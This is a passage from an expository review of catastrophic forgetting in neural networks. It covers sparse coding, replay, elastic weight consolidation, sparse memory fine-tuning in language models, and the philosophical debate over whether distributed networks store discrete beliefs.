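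### Why small steps do not predict a whole run

All these gradient formulas are approximations for small steps. The gradients change as the weights do, so two items that did not overlap at the start of training may overlap later. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, measured how much this matters in language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. For each fact in a set, they tracked how strongly the model preferred the right answer to the highest-scoring wrong one. They nudged the weights in several directions, measured how this preference changed, and used the results to predict the effect of other small nudges. The correlations between predicted and actual effects were between 0.974 and 0.998.

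Even so, Su and Zhang made five failed predictions about what the models would forget over a whole fine-tuning run. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked their method. They had more success with the more modest goal of setting an upper limit on the chance that the model would forget a given fact. A simplified limit that ignored changes in the responses during training failed for 34 facts, and for each of these the responses had changed by at least the fact's initial safety margin. A limit that accounted for those changes held in every test but covered fewer facts.

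The result of a long training run can also depend on tiny differences in the starting weights. In *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions* (1990), Kolen and Pollack trained a network with two inputs, two hidden units, one output and nine adjustable weights to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They varied two of the starting weights from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.1, trained the network from each of the 40,000 combinations and mapped how long it took to learn. Intricate, fractal-like boundaries separated regions of fast learning from regions of failure, and magnifying a small part of the map revealed more such boundaries. On a simpler task, where the map of learning times looked smooth, almost identical starting weights could still lead to quite different final weights.

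Kolen and Pollack's results suggest that two nearly identical networks could be trained on the same new material, settle on different solutions and keep different amounts of the old material. Kolen and Pollack did not test this, since each of their networks learned only one task, and they measured learning times and final weights rather than the survival of old items. A network's output varies smoothly with its weights, so these maps should not be read as showing that a tiny change in weights can suddenly erase what a network knows. The maps also cover unusually large starting weights. Few runs failed with the customary range of −0.5 to 0.5, which Kolen and Pollack described as the "eye of the storm".

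## Can sparse or orthogonal codes prevent the forgetting, and at what cost?

If forgetting comes from overlap between hidden-layer patterns, a network whose patterns overlap less should forget less. In 1991 French tested this with activation sharpening, a method that pushes a network toward sparse codes, where each item strongly activates only a few hidden units. He wanted a compromise between a look-up table, which keeps its old entries but can't generalize, and a network that spreads every item over all its hidden units, which generalizes well but forgets severely.

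### Sharpening the hidden layer

Activation sharpening adds a step to each round of backpropagation. The network computes its hidden activations for the current input, and the program picks out the k most active units. It then calculates a slightly different target for every hidden unit with activation A:

for the k most active units: target = A + α(1 − A)

for all other units: target = A − αA

French's tests used a sharpening factor α of 0.2, so each target was a fifth of the way from the current activation to 1 or 0. The program treats the difference between target and activation as an error, uses it to adjust the weights between the input and hidden layers, and then runs an ordinary round of backpropagation.

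Suppose two items evoke the hidden patterns (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5). Their overlap is 0.45 by French's measure, which takes the smaller of the two activations at each unit and averages over all units. If the network sharpens one unit per item and reaches its targets exactly, the patterns become (0.68, 0.4, 0.32, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.32, 0.68, 0.4), and the overlap falls to 0.36. Further sharpening moves them toward (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), which don't overlap.

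French tried this on his network with eight hidden units, which learned eleven associations and then a twelfth. He counted the training cycles the network needed to relearn one of the eleven, averaging over twenty runs and stopping any run at 500 cycles. The last two columns of the table come from simple combinatorics for ideal codes, in which k of the eight units are fully on and the rest are off.

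| Units sharpened (k) | Cycles to relearn | Possible codes | Chance that two random codes share no active unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | – | – |
| 1 | 81 | 8 | 88% |
| 2 | 53 | 28 | 54% |
| 3 | 175 | 56 | 18% |
| 4 | 326 | 70 | 1% |
| 5 | 346 | 56 | 0% |

The benefit disappears with more active units because the codes then almost always overlap. With four of eight units on, two codes share no units only if they are exact complements, and with five on, any two codes share at least two units. One active unit gives the least overlap, but it allows only eight codes, too few for eleven associations. French suggested using the smallest number of active units that gives more codes than there are items. For this network that number is two, which was also the best setting in the test.

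Even with two active units per item, at most four items can have entirely separate units. Sharpening therefore reduced the overlap between associations but did not eliminate it. Relearning time measures savings, so the shorter times show that more of the old association had survived in the weights, but not that the network could still produce it before relearning.

In French's preliminary experiments with sharpening, networks forgot less when the learning rate was lower, presumably because a new item's pattern had time to become sparse before it disrupted much of what the network had already learned.

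### When sparse codes run out

French had less success with a larger data set. In *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations* (French, 1994), he trained a network with ten hidden units to identify the party of 50 members of the US Congress from their voting records. He then trained it on ten invented members who belonged to one party but voted with the other on six key issues. The network completely forgot the original 50. Sharpening only a few units made relearning slower than with ordinary training, and sharpening four made it just as fast.

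French's measure of overlap hid the problem because it averages over all units, including those inactive for both items. Two identical patterns with one fully active unit out of ten have an overlap of only 0.1, yet any change to that unit's outgoing weights affects both items equally. In the voting network, the average patterns for Democrats and Republicans had little overlap by this measure, but they relied on some of the same few units. When the weights of those units changed, too few other units were active to compensate. French concluded that hidden patterns should be both well separated and spread over many units.

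He proposed a method called context biasing to produce such patterns. The program stores the hidden pattern and the correct output from the previous training example. It calculates σ, the fraction of output bits that differ between that example and the new one, and sets a target for each hidden unit:

if A is at least as high as in the previous pattern: target = A + σβ(1 − A)

if A is lower: target = (1 − σβ)A

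The coefficient β is usually 0.2 or 0.5. The greater the difference between the two correct outputs, the further the method pushes the hidden patterns apart. The method cut relearning time on the voting data by more than half.

The voting network had only one output unit, so σ was 1 when two successive members belonged to different parties and 0 when they belonged to the same one. Context biasing therefore separated the two parties, but not members of the same party. Its success is not evidence that one could change what the network stored about a single member of Congress.

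### Changing the update or the input

*Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks* (Kortge, 1990) changes how the network updates its weights and leaves the overlapping patterns as they are. Ordinary backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the unit that feeds it. Kortge replaced that activation with the unit's "novelty". He used encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input, so the difference between input and output shows which parts of a pattern are unfamiliar. He fed this difference through the first layer of weights to get novelty values for the hidden units. The network then mostly changes weights that familiar patterns do not rely on.

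The two-weight memory shows why this can work. It returned 1 for the key (1, 0) and had to learn to return −1 for (0.6, 0.8). The part of the new key orthogonal to the old one is (0, 0.8). If training changes the weights only in that direction, they go from (1, 0) to (1, −2), where both answers are correct. Learning is slower, however, because a step that would have removed the whole error under the ordinary rule now removes 64% of it. Kortge accepted slower learning of each item so that the network would remember more items.

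He trained networks with 32 inputs and 16 hidden units on 15 random patterns, one after another. The novelty rule caused less forgetting than backpropagation, although backpropagation did much better in larger networks. A more revealing test used patterns that were all variations on one prototype and therefore overlapped heavily. Larger networks did not help backpropagation with these patterns, but a small network with the novelty rule showed very little interference.

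The items in that second test shared both weights and much of their input. They were separate only in the sense that a suitable weight change could add a new item with little harm to the old ones. Finding that change was easy because an encoder network's target is the same as its input, so the output error directly shows which part of the input is new. This is not the case in a task like addition.

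The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky changed the inputs instead. According to *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, he significantly reduced forgetting by coding each input unit as −1 or 1 rather than 0 or 1. For example, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) have a dot product of 1. Replacing each 0 with −1 gives (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1), which have a dot product of 0. The two inputs are now orthogonal, even though every input unit is active for both.

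Recoding inputs from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 helps most when the inputs are unrelated. In McCloskey and Cohen's addition network, "1 + 5" and "2 + 5" each switched on seven of the 28 input units and shared six of them, so their cosine similarity is 6/7. Recoded with −1 and 1, the patterns agree on 26 units and differ on two, so their similarity is (26 − 2)/28, which is also 6/7.

In *Catastrophic Interference is Eliminated in Pretrained Networks* (1993), McRae and Hetherington reduced overlap without any special rule or code by pretraining networks on a random sample from a highly structured domain. New items that follow such a domain's regularities may also cause little forgetting because the network already gets them nearly right. If so, they can keep sharing weights and patterns with the old items. Neither effect is likely to help much with arbitrary facts, such as which nonsense syllable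 goes with which adjective.

### Memories built to be local

Some models have little overlap by design. In Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory, each of the million storage locations has a 1,000-bit address and 1,000 counters. To store a 1,000-bit string, the memory selects the locations, about a thousand in all, whose addresses differ from the string's address in at most 450 places. At each one, it raises the counter for every 1 in the string and lowers the counter for every 0. To read the string back, it adds up the counters for each bit across the selected locations and takes the sign of each total.

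Two random items share only about one of their thousand locations, so they are stored almost separately. But after 10,000 items, each location holds parts of about ten of them. The memory still relies on superposition, and it works because the unwanted contributions mostly cancel in the totals, as Hinton and colleagues had expected in neural networks.

Kruschke's ALCOVE, a model of how people learn categories, does something similar with a neural network. Each hidden unit has a position in the input space, and its activation falls off exponentially with its distance from the current input. An input therefore activates only nearby units, so learning about it leaves the outgoing weights of distant units mostly unchanged. Widening the region each unit responds to makes the network generalize further but also increases interference. If the regions are narrow enough, ALCOVE behaves much like a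 look-up table.

### Does less overlap mean less generalization?

French thought this trade-off was inevitable because, in his view, the best generalization uses as much information about the input as possible, and a sparse code forces that information through a bottleneck. Lewandowsky disagreed, reporting at the 1993 workshop that some methods, including activation sharpening, greatly reduced interference without harming generalization. These methods made the final weights more robust but did not change how each hidden unit responds to its inputs. Generalization suffered when a method narrowed the units' responses until they no longer overlapped, as ALCOVE can do.

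French replied that Lewandowsky had measured only the overall level of output activation, which can stay the same while the pattern changes. In his example, a network with three hidden units and five output units learns three items, each with its own hidden unit. The second and fourth output units are off for all three items, so their incoming weights all become strongly negative and they stay off whatever the input. An ordinary network would use all five output units to respond to new inputs, so it could distinguish more of those inputs. But nothing in the training data indicated when those two units should be on, so the more varied output isn't necessarily better generalization.

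His argument about the number of codes is more convincing. A network with ten hidden units and one active unit per item has only ten codes, so it cannot learn fifteen categories. With two hidden units, such a network can't learn even three items, which an ordinary network of the same size learns easily. Sparse codes thus reduce interference partly by reducing capacity. This matters much less in a very large layer, where 1,000 units with ten active at a time allow more than 10²³ codes, though at most 100 of them can have no units in common.

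Generalization can damage memory. In *An Analysis of Catastrophic Interference* (1995), Sharkey and Sharkey called the loss of discrimination that can occur in encoder networks like Ratcliff's "catastrophic remembering". A network that has learned to copy any input generalizes perfectly and forgets nothing, but it treats every new item as familiar. A good remedy for forgetting therefore has to preserve the differences between items as well as the correct outputs for old ones.

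Reusing hidden units does not always cause forgetting. Networks forget most when two tasks are moderately similar, which Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues attributed in 2022 to a trade-off between activating new units for the second task and reusing units that already serve the first. Evron and colleagues also found that forgetting was greatest at moderate similarity in linear models.

### Remedies that leave storage shared

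The simplest remedy is rehearsal, now usually called replay, which mixes old items into the new training. It works even when the old and new items use the same weights and have overlapping patterns, because the updates for the old items correct the damage. Successful replay shows that some set of weights fits both the old and new items. The items are then separate under intervention in a limited sense, since someone who has the old data can find a change that adds the new item and preserves the rest. Replay doesn't show that the items are separate by place or by direction.

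Replay normally needs the old data. In 1995, Anthony Robins avoided this with what he called pseudopatterns. Before new training begins, the program feeds random inputs to the network and records each input with its output as a pseudopattern. It then mixes these pairs with the new material. Although the inputs are random, together the pairs approximate what the network has learned. The approximation is imperfect, so pseudopatterns protect old learning less well than the original items.

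In the same year, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids catastrophic interference with two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and then gradually passes them to the neocortex, which slowly learns the structure common to many experiences. A new memory is therefore stored apart from most older knowledge at first and later becomes part of the shared store.

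*Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks* (French, 1997) objects that slow teaching is not enough, because the neocortex would still lose old knowledge unless it also rehearsed that knowledge. Rehearsal can't always depend on encountering the old items again. French, for example, could vividly remember his grandfather's kitchen table after twenty years without seeing it, though he had seen thousands of other tables since. He built a network with an early-processing part and a final-storage part. The early-processing part learns each new item together with pseudopatterns from final storage, and the program then copies its weights into final storage. This network learned items in sequence and forgot them gradually.

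Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs neither old data nor pseudopatterns while it trains on a new task. It adds a penalty to the new training objective:

penalty = ½ λ Σ F (w − w′)²

The sum runs over all the weights. For each weight, w′ is its value after the old task, and F estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. λ sets the overall strength of the protection. Van de Ven and colleagues classify such methods as parameter regularization, one of six main approaches to continual learning.

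The penalty works best when different tasks depend on different weights, and it can fail when tasks share weights and are separated only by direction. Suppose the two-weight memory has learned to return 1 for (0.6, 0.8) and must now return −1 for (−0.8, 0.6). These keys are at right angles, so ordinary training leaves the old answer unchanged. The weights that fit the new item with the smallest penalty are about (1.55, 0.40), which raise the old answer to 1.25. This happens because the penalty counts the change in each weight separately and doesn't account for changes that would cancel in the old answer. When the penalty does prevent forgetting in a large network, this suggests that the old task left some weights largely unused, but it doesn't show that each fact within the task has its own weights.

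### Sparse updates in language models

Most weights in an ordinary language model help process every word. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of about 1.3 billion weights in which a memory layer replaces one of the usual blocks. The layer has a million slots, each with a key and a value. It compares the current activations with the keys, retrieves the best matches and returns a weighted mixture of their values. It uses only a tiny fraction of the slots for any one word.

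Lin and colleagues taught this model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. For each batch of training text, they updated the values of only the 500 slots most distinctive to that batch. A slot ranked higher the more often the batch used it and the fewer of 1,000 batches of general text used it. They compared this method with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights that affect every input. On Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions, the score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts, so its advantage did not come from learning less.

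A memory layer alone was not enough to prevent the forgetting. When Lin and colleagues updated every slot that a batch used, the model forgot more than when they updated only selected slots, probably because some slots also serve general purposes such as grammar. Selecting slots kept the new facts largely in different slots from the knowledge that the other questions tested. But no fact had a slot to itself. Different wordings of the same fact typically shared 100 to 500 slots, though the model could learn the fact with fewer. For the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp*, the wordings shared 169 slots, and updating 25 was enough for the model to answer correctly.

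Two studies by the same four researchers added memory layers to an existing model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested two rules for choosing memory slots, and which rule better preserved old knowledge depended on the new task. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) trained the model on four-choice medical exam questions. It measured forgetting with trivia questions and with perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

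| Method | Medical questions correct | Perplexity | Trivia questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory added to the original blocks | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Sparse memory replacing the original blocks | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

The added memory caused almost no forgetting, but it learned only about half as much as the other two methods. A variant that could adjust the memory's overall influence reached 37.8% on the medical questions, but its trivia score fell to 22.3%. These results are weaker evidence for sparse updates than Lin and colleagues' result, because the methods did not learn equally well. Gupta and colleagues also did not separate the effect of sparse updates from the effect of initially training the memory layers. Replacing the original blocks did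 a lot of damage even though the later updates were just as sparse.

Sparse updates can also help in models without memory layers. *From Parameters to Data* (2026) describes training only about a tenth of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, and freezing the other heads and the blocks between the attention layers. The model's MMLU score fell from 74.2 to 67.5, compared with 56.3 after full fine-tuning on the same data. Sparse training still lowered the score by nearly seven points, even though most of the weights that held the old knowledge had not changed. Evidently, knowledge can stay where it was stored while changes elsewhere in the network stop the model from using it properly.

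*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) compares sparse models with a dense one of similar initial quality. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small blocks, called experts, and a router sends each word to only a few of them, here three of 24. The researchers trained the models further on books, mathematics, code or German. On average, the dense model forgot 21% more than the mixture-of-experts model. A third model, which also routes words to different attention components, forgot 3% less than the mixture-of-experts model. Using different experts for different words evidently separated the stored knowledge only a little, since even the best model still forgot most of what the dense model did.

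Replay made a much larger difference. When Chu and colleagues drew a quarter of the training text from the original material, forgetting fell by about 70% in all three models, while gains on the new material fell by about 6%. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, likewise finds that sparse updates consistently help but that access to old data is the most reliable remedy.

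Lin and colleagues object that replay becomes less practical as a model learns more, because there is more to rehearse. *Forgetting in Language Models* points out that language models can at least generate rehearsal text resembling their original training data, which provides much better pseudopatterns than the random inputs Robins had to use.

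## Does forgetting show that stored facts are not separate?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network that stores knowledge in superposition, then nobody has ever believed anything. They did not argue that memory does work this way, and they expected some readers to reject such networks as models of the mind because people do have beliefs.

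They start from the ordinary assumption that beliefs are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable" states that help to cause other beliefs and behavior. A belief is functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose it alone, and if it can affect what the person thinks or does on one occasion and not on another. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one did.

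### Sixteen propositions and a seventeenth

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to classify propositions as true or false. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight input units encode an animal and the other eight encode something it might have, so "dogs" is 11000011 and "fur" is 00001111. They used backpropagation to train the network on ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in the training set.

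Network B learned the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In an older kind of model, which has a labeled node for each proposition, the extra proposition would have its own node. But networks A and B differed in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues found no part of B that corresponded to the extra proposition. Every answer drew on many weights, each of which also contributed to many other answers. They concluded that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether one stored proposition helped to cause a particular output. If a state counts as a belief only when we can ask this about it, a network like A has no beliefs.

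The comparison between A and B is weaker evidence than it looks. Ramsey and colleagues trained B on all seventeen propositions from the start, so B had no earlier learning to lose and the comparison does not test interference. It also lacks a control, such as two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions from different starting weights. Kolen and Pollack found that almost identical starting weights can lead to quite different final weights, so many of the differences between A and B may have had nothing to do with the seventeenth proposition.

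Network A could also store the new proposition separately from the original sixteen. "Eggs" is coded as 11001000, and the first two units are off in all sixteen original propositions. A weight from a unit that is off contributes nothing to the answer, and backpropagation does not change it. The eight weights from those two units to the four hidden units therefore play no part in anything the network has learned. Someone could set them so that "Fish have eggs" produces the same hidden pattern as "Fish have fins". The network would then call the new proposition true, and none of its sixteen original answers would change. Restoring the eight weights would delete the proposition. The supposedly senseless question would also have an answer, because these weights contribute nothing when the network judges "Dogs have fur".

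This does not show that B stored the proposition in this way. The eight weights would also affect "Dogs have eggs", so they encode something closer to "has eggs" than to a fact about fish. Ordinary training on "Fish have eggs" alone would change 37 of the network's 73 weights and biases, and 29 of those also serve other propositions. It could therefore damage old answers even though there was a harmless way to add the new one.

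### Discrete but hard to find

Ramsey and colleagues considered that a network might keep its propositions separate in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, making it hard to locate in the raw memory, yet someone who knew the system well enough could erase that sentence and leave the others alone. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they could not rule out such a hidden code in a network, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely, which was reasonable in 1990, when hardly anyone was looking for one. Braun and colleagues have since tried to find one by searching for combinations of weights that each implement one piece of knowledge.

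Others had suggested to them that a belief is the pattern of hidden activations a proposition evokes. They replied that a belief lasts longer than an activation pattern. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even if they haven't thought about it today, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time.

A better candidate is the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern, much as sugar is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that dispositions last, but denied that they are discrete. They saw no way for Clouseau's belief about the train to be active while his belief about the hotel was inactive, because the same weights underlie all of a network's dispositions.

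Sharing weights does not always have this consequence. In the two-weight memory, items with keys at right angles contributed nothing to each other's answers, and when the keys overlapped, simple arithmetic gave the size of each contribution. The output of a network with a hidden layer may not divide so neatly into contributions from each item, and Clouseau's case may have no clear answer there. If so, the reason is how the items interact, which shared weights alone do not determine.

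Ramsey and colleagues also discussed the objection that people can learn where the car keys are from a single sentence, while a network like A would need extensive retraining. They answered that this could only show that such networks are bad models of human memory, which would not affect their conditional claim. The reply is logically sound, but it limits what we can conclude about people from catastrophic interference. The more severely a network forgets, the less it resembles human memory, and the less we can infer from its storage about whether people have beliefs.

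### Causes without separate parts

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, identified the weak step in the argument by Ramsey and colleagues. They went from the premise that no identifiable part of the network represents a single proposition to the conclusion that no single proposition's representation causes anything. This follows only if a cause has to be a discrete part, which they did not argue for. Egan compared beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anemia, which is a distinct cause in genetics even if its molecules are not a natural unit in biochemistry. The example is unfortunate, because biochemists had traced the disease to a single amino acid in the 1950s, but the general point does not depend on it, since sciences often describe causes that look arbitrary at a lower level.

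Egan also doubted that people lose beliefs strictly one at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can call him. Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, likewise defended a moderate holism, on which beliefs are partly dependent on one another and partly discrete. Any test of whether a network stores facts separately must therefore count changes to unrelated facts as evidence against separateness, but not changes to what follows from the removed fact.

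Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attacked the narrower assumption that whenever the units and weights encoding one item are active, every other item they encode is active too. Their counterexample, as Egan describes it, is a very simple distributed network that can gain or lose a single representation. One rejoinder is that no feature of their model is really both discrete and distributed. The same objection could be raised against the eight spare weights in Network A, since they would serve only propositions about eggs. It doesn't apply to a network with keys at right angles, because every weight in that network serves every item.

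One can also accept that nobody can pick out symbols inside Network A and still see no conflict with ordinary talk of beliefs. The network might help to explain how a believer works.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to identify the belief behind an action without finding that belief in the network. As Stich describes it in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. For example, someone who sees a car crash and calls the emergency services would not have called without the belief that there had been a crash, but would still have called without the belief that cats have fur.

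Stich objected that this test fails when either of two beliefs would have been enough. Suppose Clouseau suspects the butler because of what he believes about the train. If he had not known about the train, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly indicate that his belief about the train did not cause his suspicion. Such cases are not unusual, since people often have several reasons for the same conclusion.

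Applying Clark's test to a network means removing one stored item and checking whether the output changes. The experimenter must be able to remove that item and leave the rest, so the test presupposes that the items are separate under intervention and cannot establish this by itself. Stich's objection also applies. If the output stays the same when either item is removed but changes when both are, then either item was sufficient, but we still don't know which one the network used.

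In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich (1994) reports that Clark later conceded more, rejecting the idea that ordinary talk of beliefs requires them to be straightforward causes. On this view, having beliefs is largely a matter of behaving in ways that others can predict by attributing beliefs, but it also requires conscious experience and the ability to recognize one's own mistakes. Stich doubted that his cat could judge that it had misapplied a concept, though his family was sure that it had beliefs. He also complained that philosophers, himself included, had been deciding what ordinary people think a belief is without empirical evidence.

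Stich had by then also lost confidence in the original argument. Beliefs could exist even if much of what people assume about them is false, just as the planets existed when people were badly wrong about them. This dispute is about the word "belief", so experiments on a network will not settle it, though they can address whether one stored fact can change without the others.

### From forgetting to storage

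In *Superpositional connectionism* (1993), a reply to a critic, Marinov, Clark conceded that networks are not distinctive merely because they break concepts into small features and learn from statistics. Conventional programs can do this too. ID3, for example, learns a decision tree, a branching series of questions, from a set of examples. But two systems that give the same answers may store what they know quite differently. Clark thought the difference shows best while the systems are learning, and again when they are trained further on something new.

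This is good advice. A look-up table and a network may agree on every problem in a test and then respond very differently to the next lesson. But Clark was reasoning from superposed storage to its effects. To reason from forgetting back to storage, and from there to Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion, takes several more assumptions:

1. Ordinary training on new items sharply lowers a network's performance on old ones.
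2. If performance on an item falls, training has damaged what the network stored about it.
3. If training on one item damages another, the same weights hold both.
4. If the same weights hold two items, nobody can add, remove or use one without the other.
5. Therefore the network does not store its items separately.

The 1989 experiments established the first premise for small networks trained in strict sequence. The trouble lies in the three that follow.

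If a weight "holds" every item whose answer it affects, then it is almost true by definition that damage to old items implies shared weights. However, the new training may itself have created the sharing. In Network A, training on "Fish have eggs" would alter 29 weights and biases that other propositions rely on, although eight spare weights would have been enough. As Sutton explained, gradient descent tends to rework hidden units that are already in use. The damage therefore shows where training put the new item, but there may have been room for it elsewhere.

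Items that share weights can still be separable, as the keys at right angles show. This can be true in large networks too. Yang and colleagues' language model lost many old answers during ordinary fine-tuning, but it learned new ones without that loss when its weights were changed in other ways.

### Losing the answers and keeping the facts

The second premise, that a fall in performance means damage to the stored item, is false because a network's answer also depends on other parts of the network, which training can spoil. The simplest example is a shared output bias, a number that the network adds to every answer.

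A hypothetical memory works almost like a look-up table. Each item has its own weight, and the memory's output for an item is that weight plus a bias shared by all items. The old items all have a weight of 1 and the bias is 0, so the memory returns 1 for each of them. It then learns three new items, one after another, whose weights start at 0 and whose targets are −1. Learning each item corrects its whole error, half by changing the item's own weight and half by changing the bias.

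| After learning | Bias | Weight of each old item | Answer for each old item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old items only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First new item | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second new item | −0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Third new item | −0.875 | 1 | 0.125 |

Three lessons have almost erased the old answers, however many there were, without changing the weights that distinguish one old item from another. Resetting the bias to 0 restores every old answer. This makes the new answers too weak, but further training of their own weights could correct that without changing anything else.

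The items share the bias weight, so the third premise survives if that counts as shared storage. But the bias contains nothing about any particular item, and sharing it does not prevent changing one item alone. Network A also has an output bias, and a long run of lessons on false propositions could push all its answers toward "false".

A shift in the bias moves every output by the same amount, before any final step that squeezes it into a fixed range, whether or not the old item resembles the new ones. True propositions still score higher than false ones, so moving the threshold between "true" and "false" recovers the right answers. Forgetting caused by overlap should instead be worse for some items than for others. A bias probably explains little of the loss in McCloskey and Cohen's addition network. The answers to the ones problems run from 2 to 10 and those to the twos from 3 to 11, so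 a general preference for recent answers would not rule out many of the old ones.

A change in which task the network infers is harder to rule out. A network that had kept both sets of sums but treated every problem as a twos problem would answer 7 to "1 + 5" and score zero on the ones. In McCloskey and Cohen's word-list experiment, the network tended toward the second list's answer when the input specified the first list. That could mean that new associations had overwritten the old ones, or that the network had stopped using the part of the input that identified the list. Counting right and wrong answers cannot distinguish these explanations. Examining the particular errors helps a little, and trying to recover the old answers helps more.

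Language models are more prone to this problem than the early networks, because they usually have to infer from the wording what kind of answer a user wants. A model fine-tuned on thousands of multiple-choice questions might reply to an open question with a single letter. A grader would mark that answer wrong even if the model's weights still stored the relevant facts.

### Which parts should be separate?

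In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. Heat in a building, for example, evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms, so one can study each room by itself over an hour or so, but not over a week. The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson later contrasted such systems with integrated ones, in which the organization of the whole determines so much of what each part does that one cannot assign the parts separate functions.

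Whether a neural network is an integrated system depends on what we take its parts to be. Catastrophic interference makes networks look integrated, and Ramsey and colleagues describe Network A in much the same way. In the two-weight memory with keys at right angles, neither weight has a function of its own, so the memory is integrated if its parts are single weights. But the final weights, (1.4, 0.2), are also the first key minus the second. They extend 1 along the first key and −1 along the second, which gives one number per item, as in a look-up table, so the memory is fully decomposable if its parts are directions.

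Simon's distinction between the short and the long run also applies to neural networks. Because gradients change during training, a network can be nearly decomposable during a small edit but not during long fine-tuning.

### Three predictions about what comes back

When a network loses an answer, either the stored item is gone (erasure) or it is still in the weights and something else prevents the network from using it (hidden access). Separateness by direction is compatible with both explanations, because it concerns how items relate to one another. For example, an item could be separate from nearly everything else the network stores, and training on the few items that overlap with it could still erase it. Erasure, hidden access and separateness by direction predict different results in experiments on relearning, recovery and editing.

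| | Relearning | Recovery without the old answers | Targeted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old item is erased | No faster than for equally difficult new material | None beyond what the network can guess | An edit has to supply the answer again |
| The item is stored but hidden | Much faster than for new material | A change of wording, or a small repair elsewhere, can restore it | One repair may restore many items at once |
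| Items are separate by direction | Relearning one item leaves the others as they are | Repairing one item does not restore the others | An edit can change one item and spare the rest, even if it alters weights they all use |

Fast relearning is the weakest of these tests, because a partly erased item should also be relearned faster than a new one. Experimenters also need a comparison with new material, like Hetherington and Seidenberg's. Even the recovery of items that nobody retrained is not conclusive, because practice on some damaged items can partly repair others. In the two-weight memory, for example, every lesson moved the weights closer to the point where both answers were right.

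Recovery is better evidence that the answers were still stored when the repair contains no information about them. If resetting one weight restores the answers to a hundred unrelated questions, those answers must have been in the other weights, because a single weight of ordinary precision cannot store them all. In a language model, recovery after retraining on material unrelated to the lost facts can provide similar evidence. A failed attempt shows much less, since the experimenter may not have found the right repair.

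Targeted edits test Ramsey and colleagues' claim most directly, because the claim is about whether one item can change alone. Here too, a successful edit is more informative than a failed one. If an edit changes one fact and its consequences but leaves unrelated facts intact, those facts are separate under that intervention, even if the network forgets badly in ordinary training. If the edit also changes unrelated facts, it overlapped with them, but a more precise edit might leave them intact.

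## When fine-tuning makes a language model forget, is the knowledge erased or hidden?

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge amount of text. Its developers then usually train it further, in stages called post-training, to follow instructions, write code or reason step by step. Post-training resembles McCloskey and Cohen's experiment, in which a network learned the twos addition facts after the ones, because the new material often leaves out the old. Models do lose correct answers during post-training, but researchers have since recovered many of them, and in one experiment the answers returned without any repair.

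### How much do language models forget?

Comparing a model's average score before and after further training can miss forgetting, because a model that forgets one US president and learns another keeps the same average. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore tracks individual questions. It defines forgetting as the share of questions that a model answers correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it, and backward transfer as the share that goes from wrong to right.

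On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. If each question has k options and the model's accuracy is a before training and a′ afterwards, the forgetting expected from luck alone is

(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − a′).

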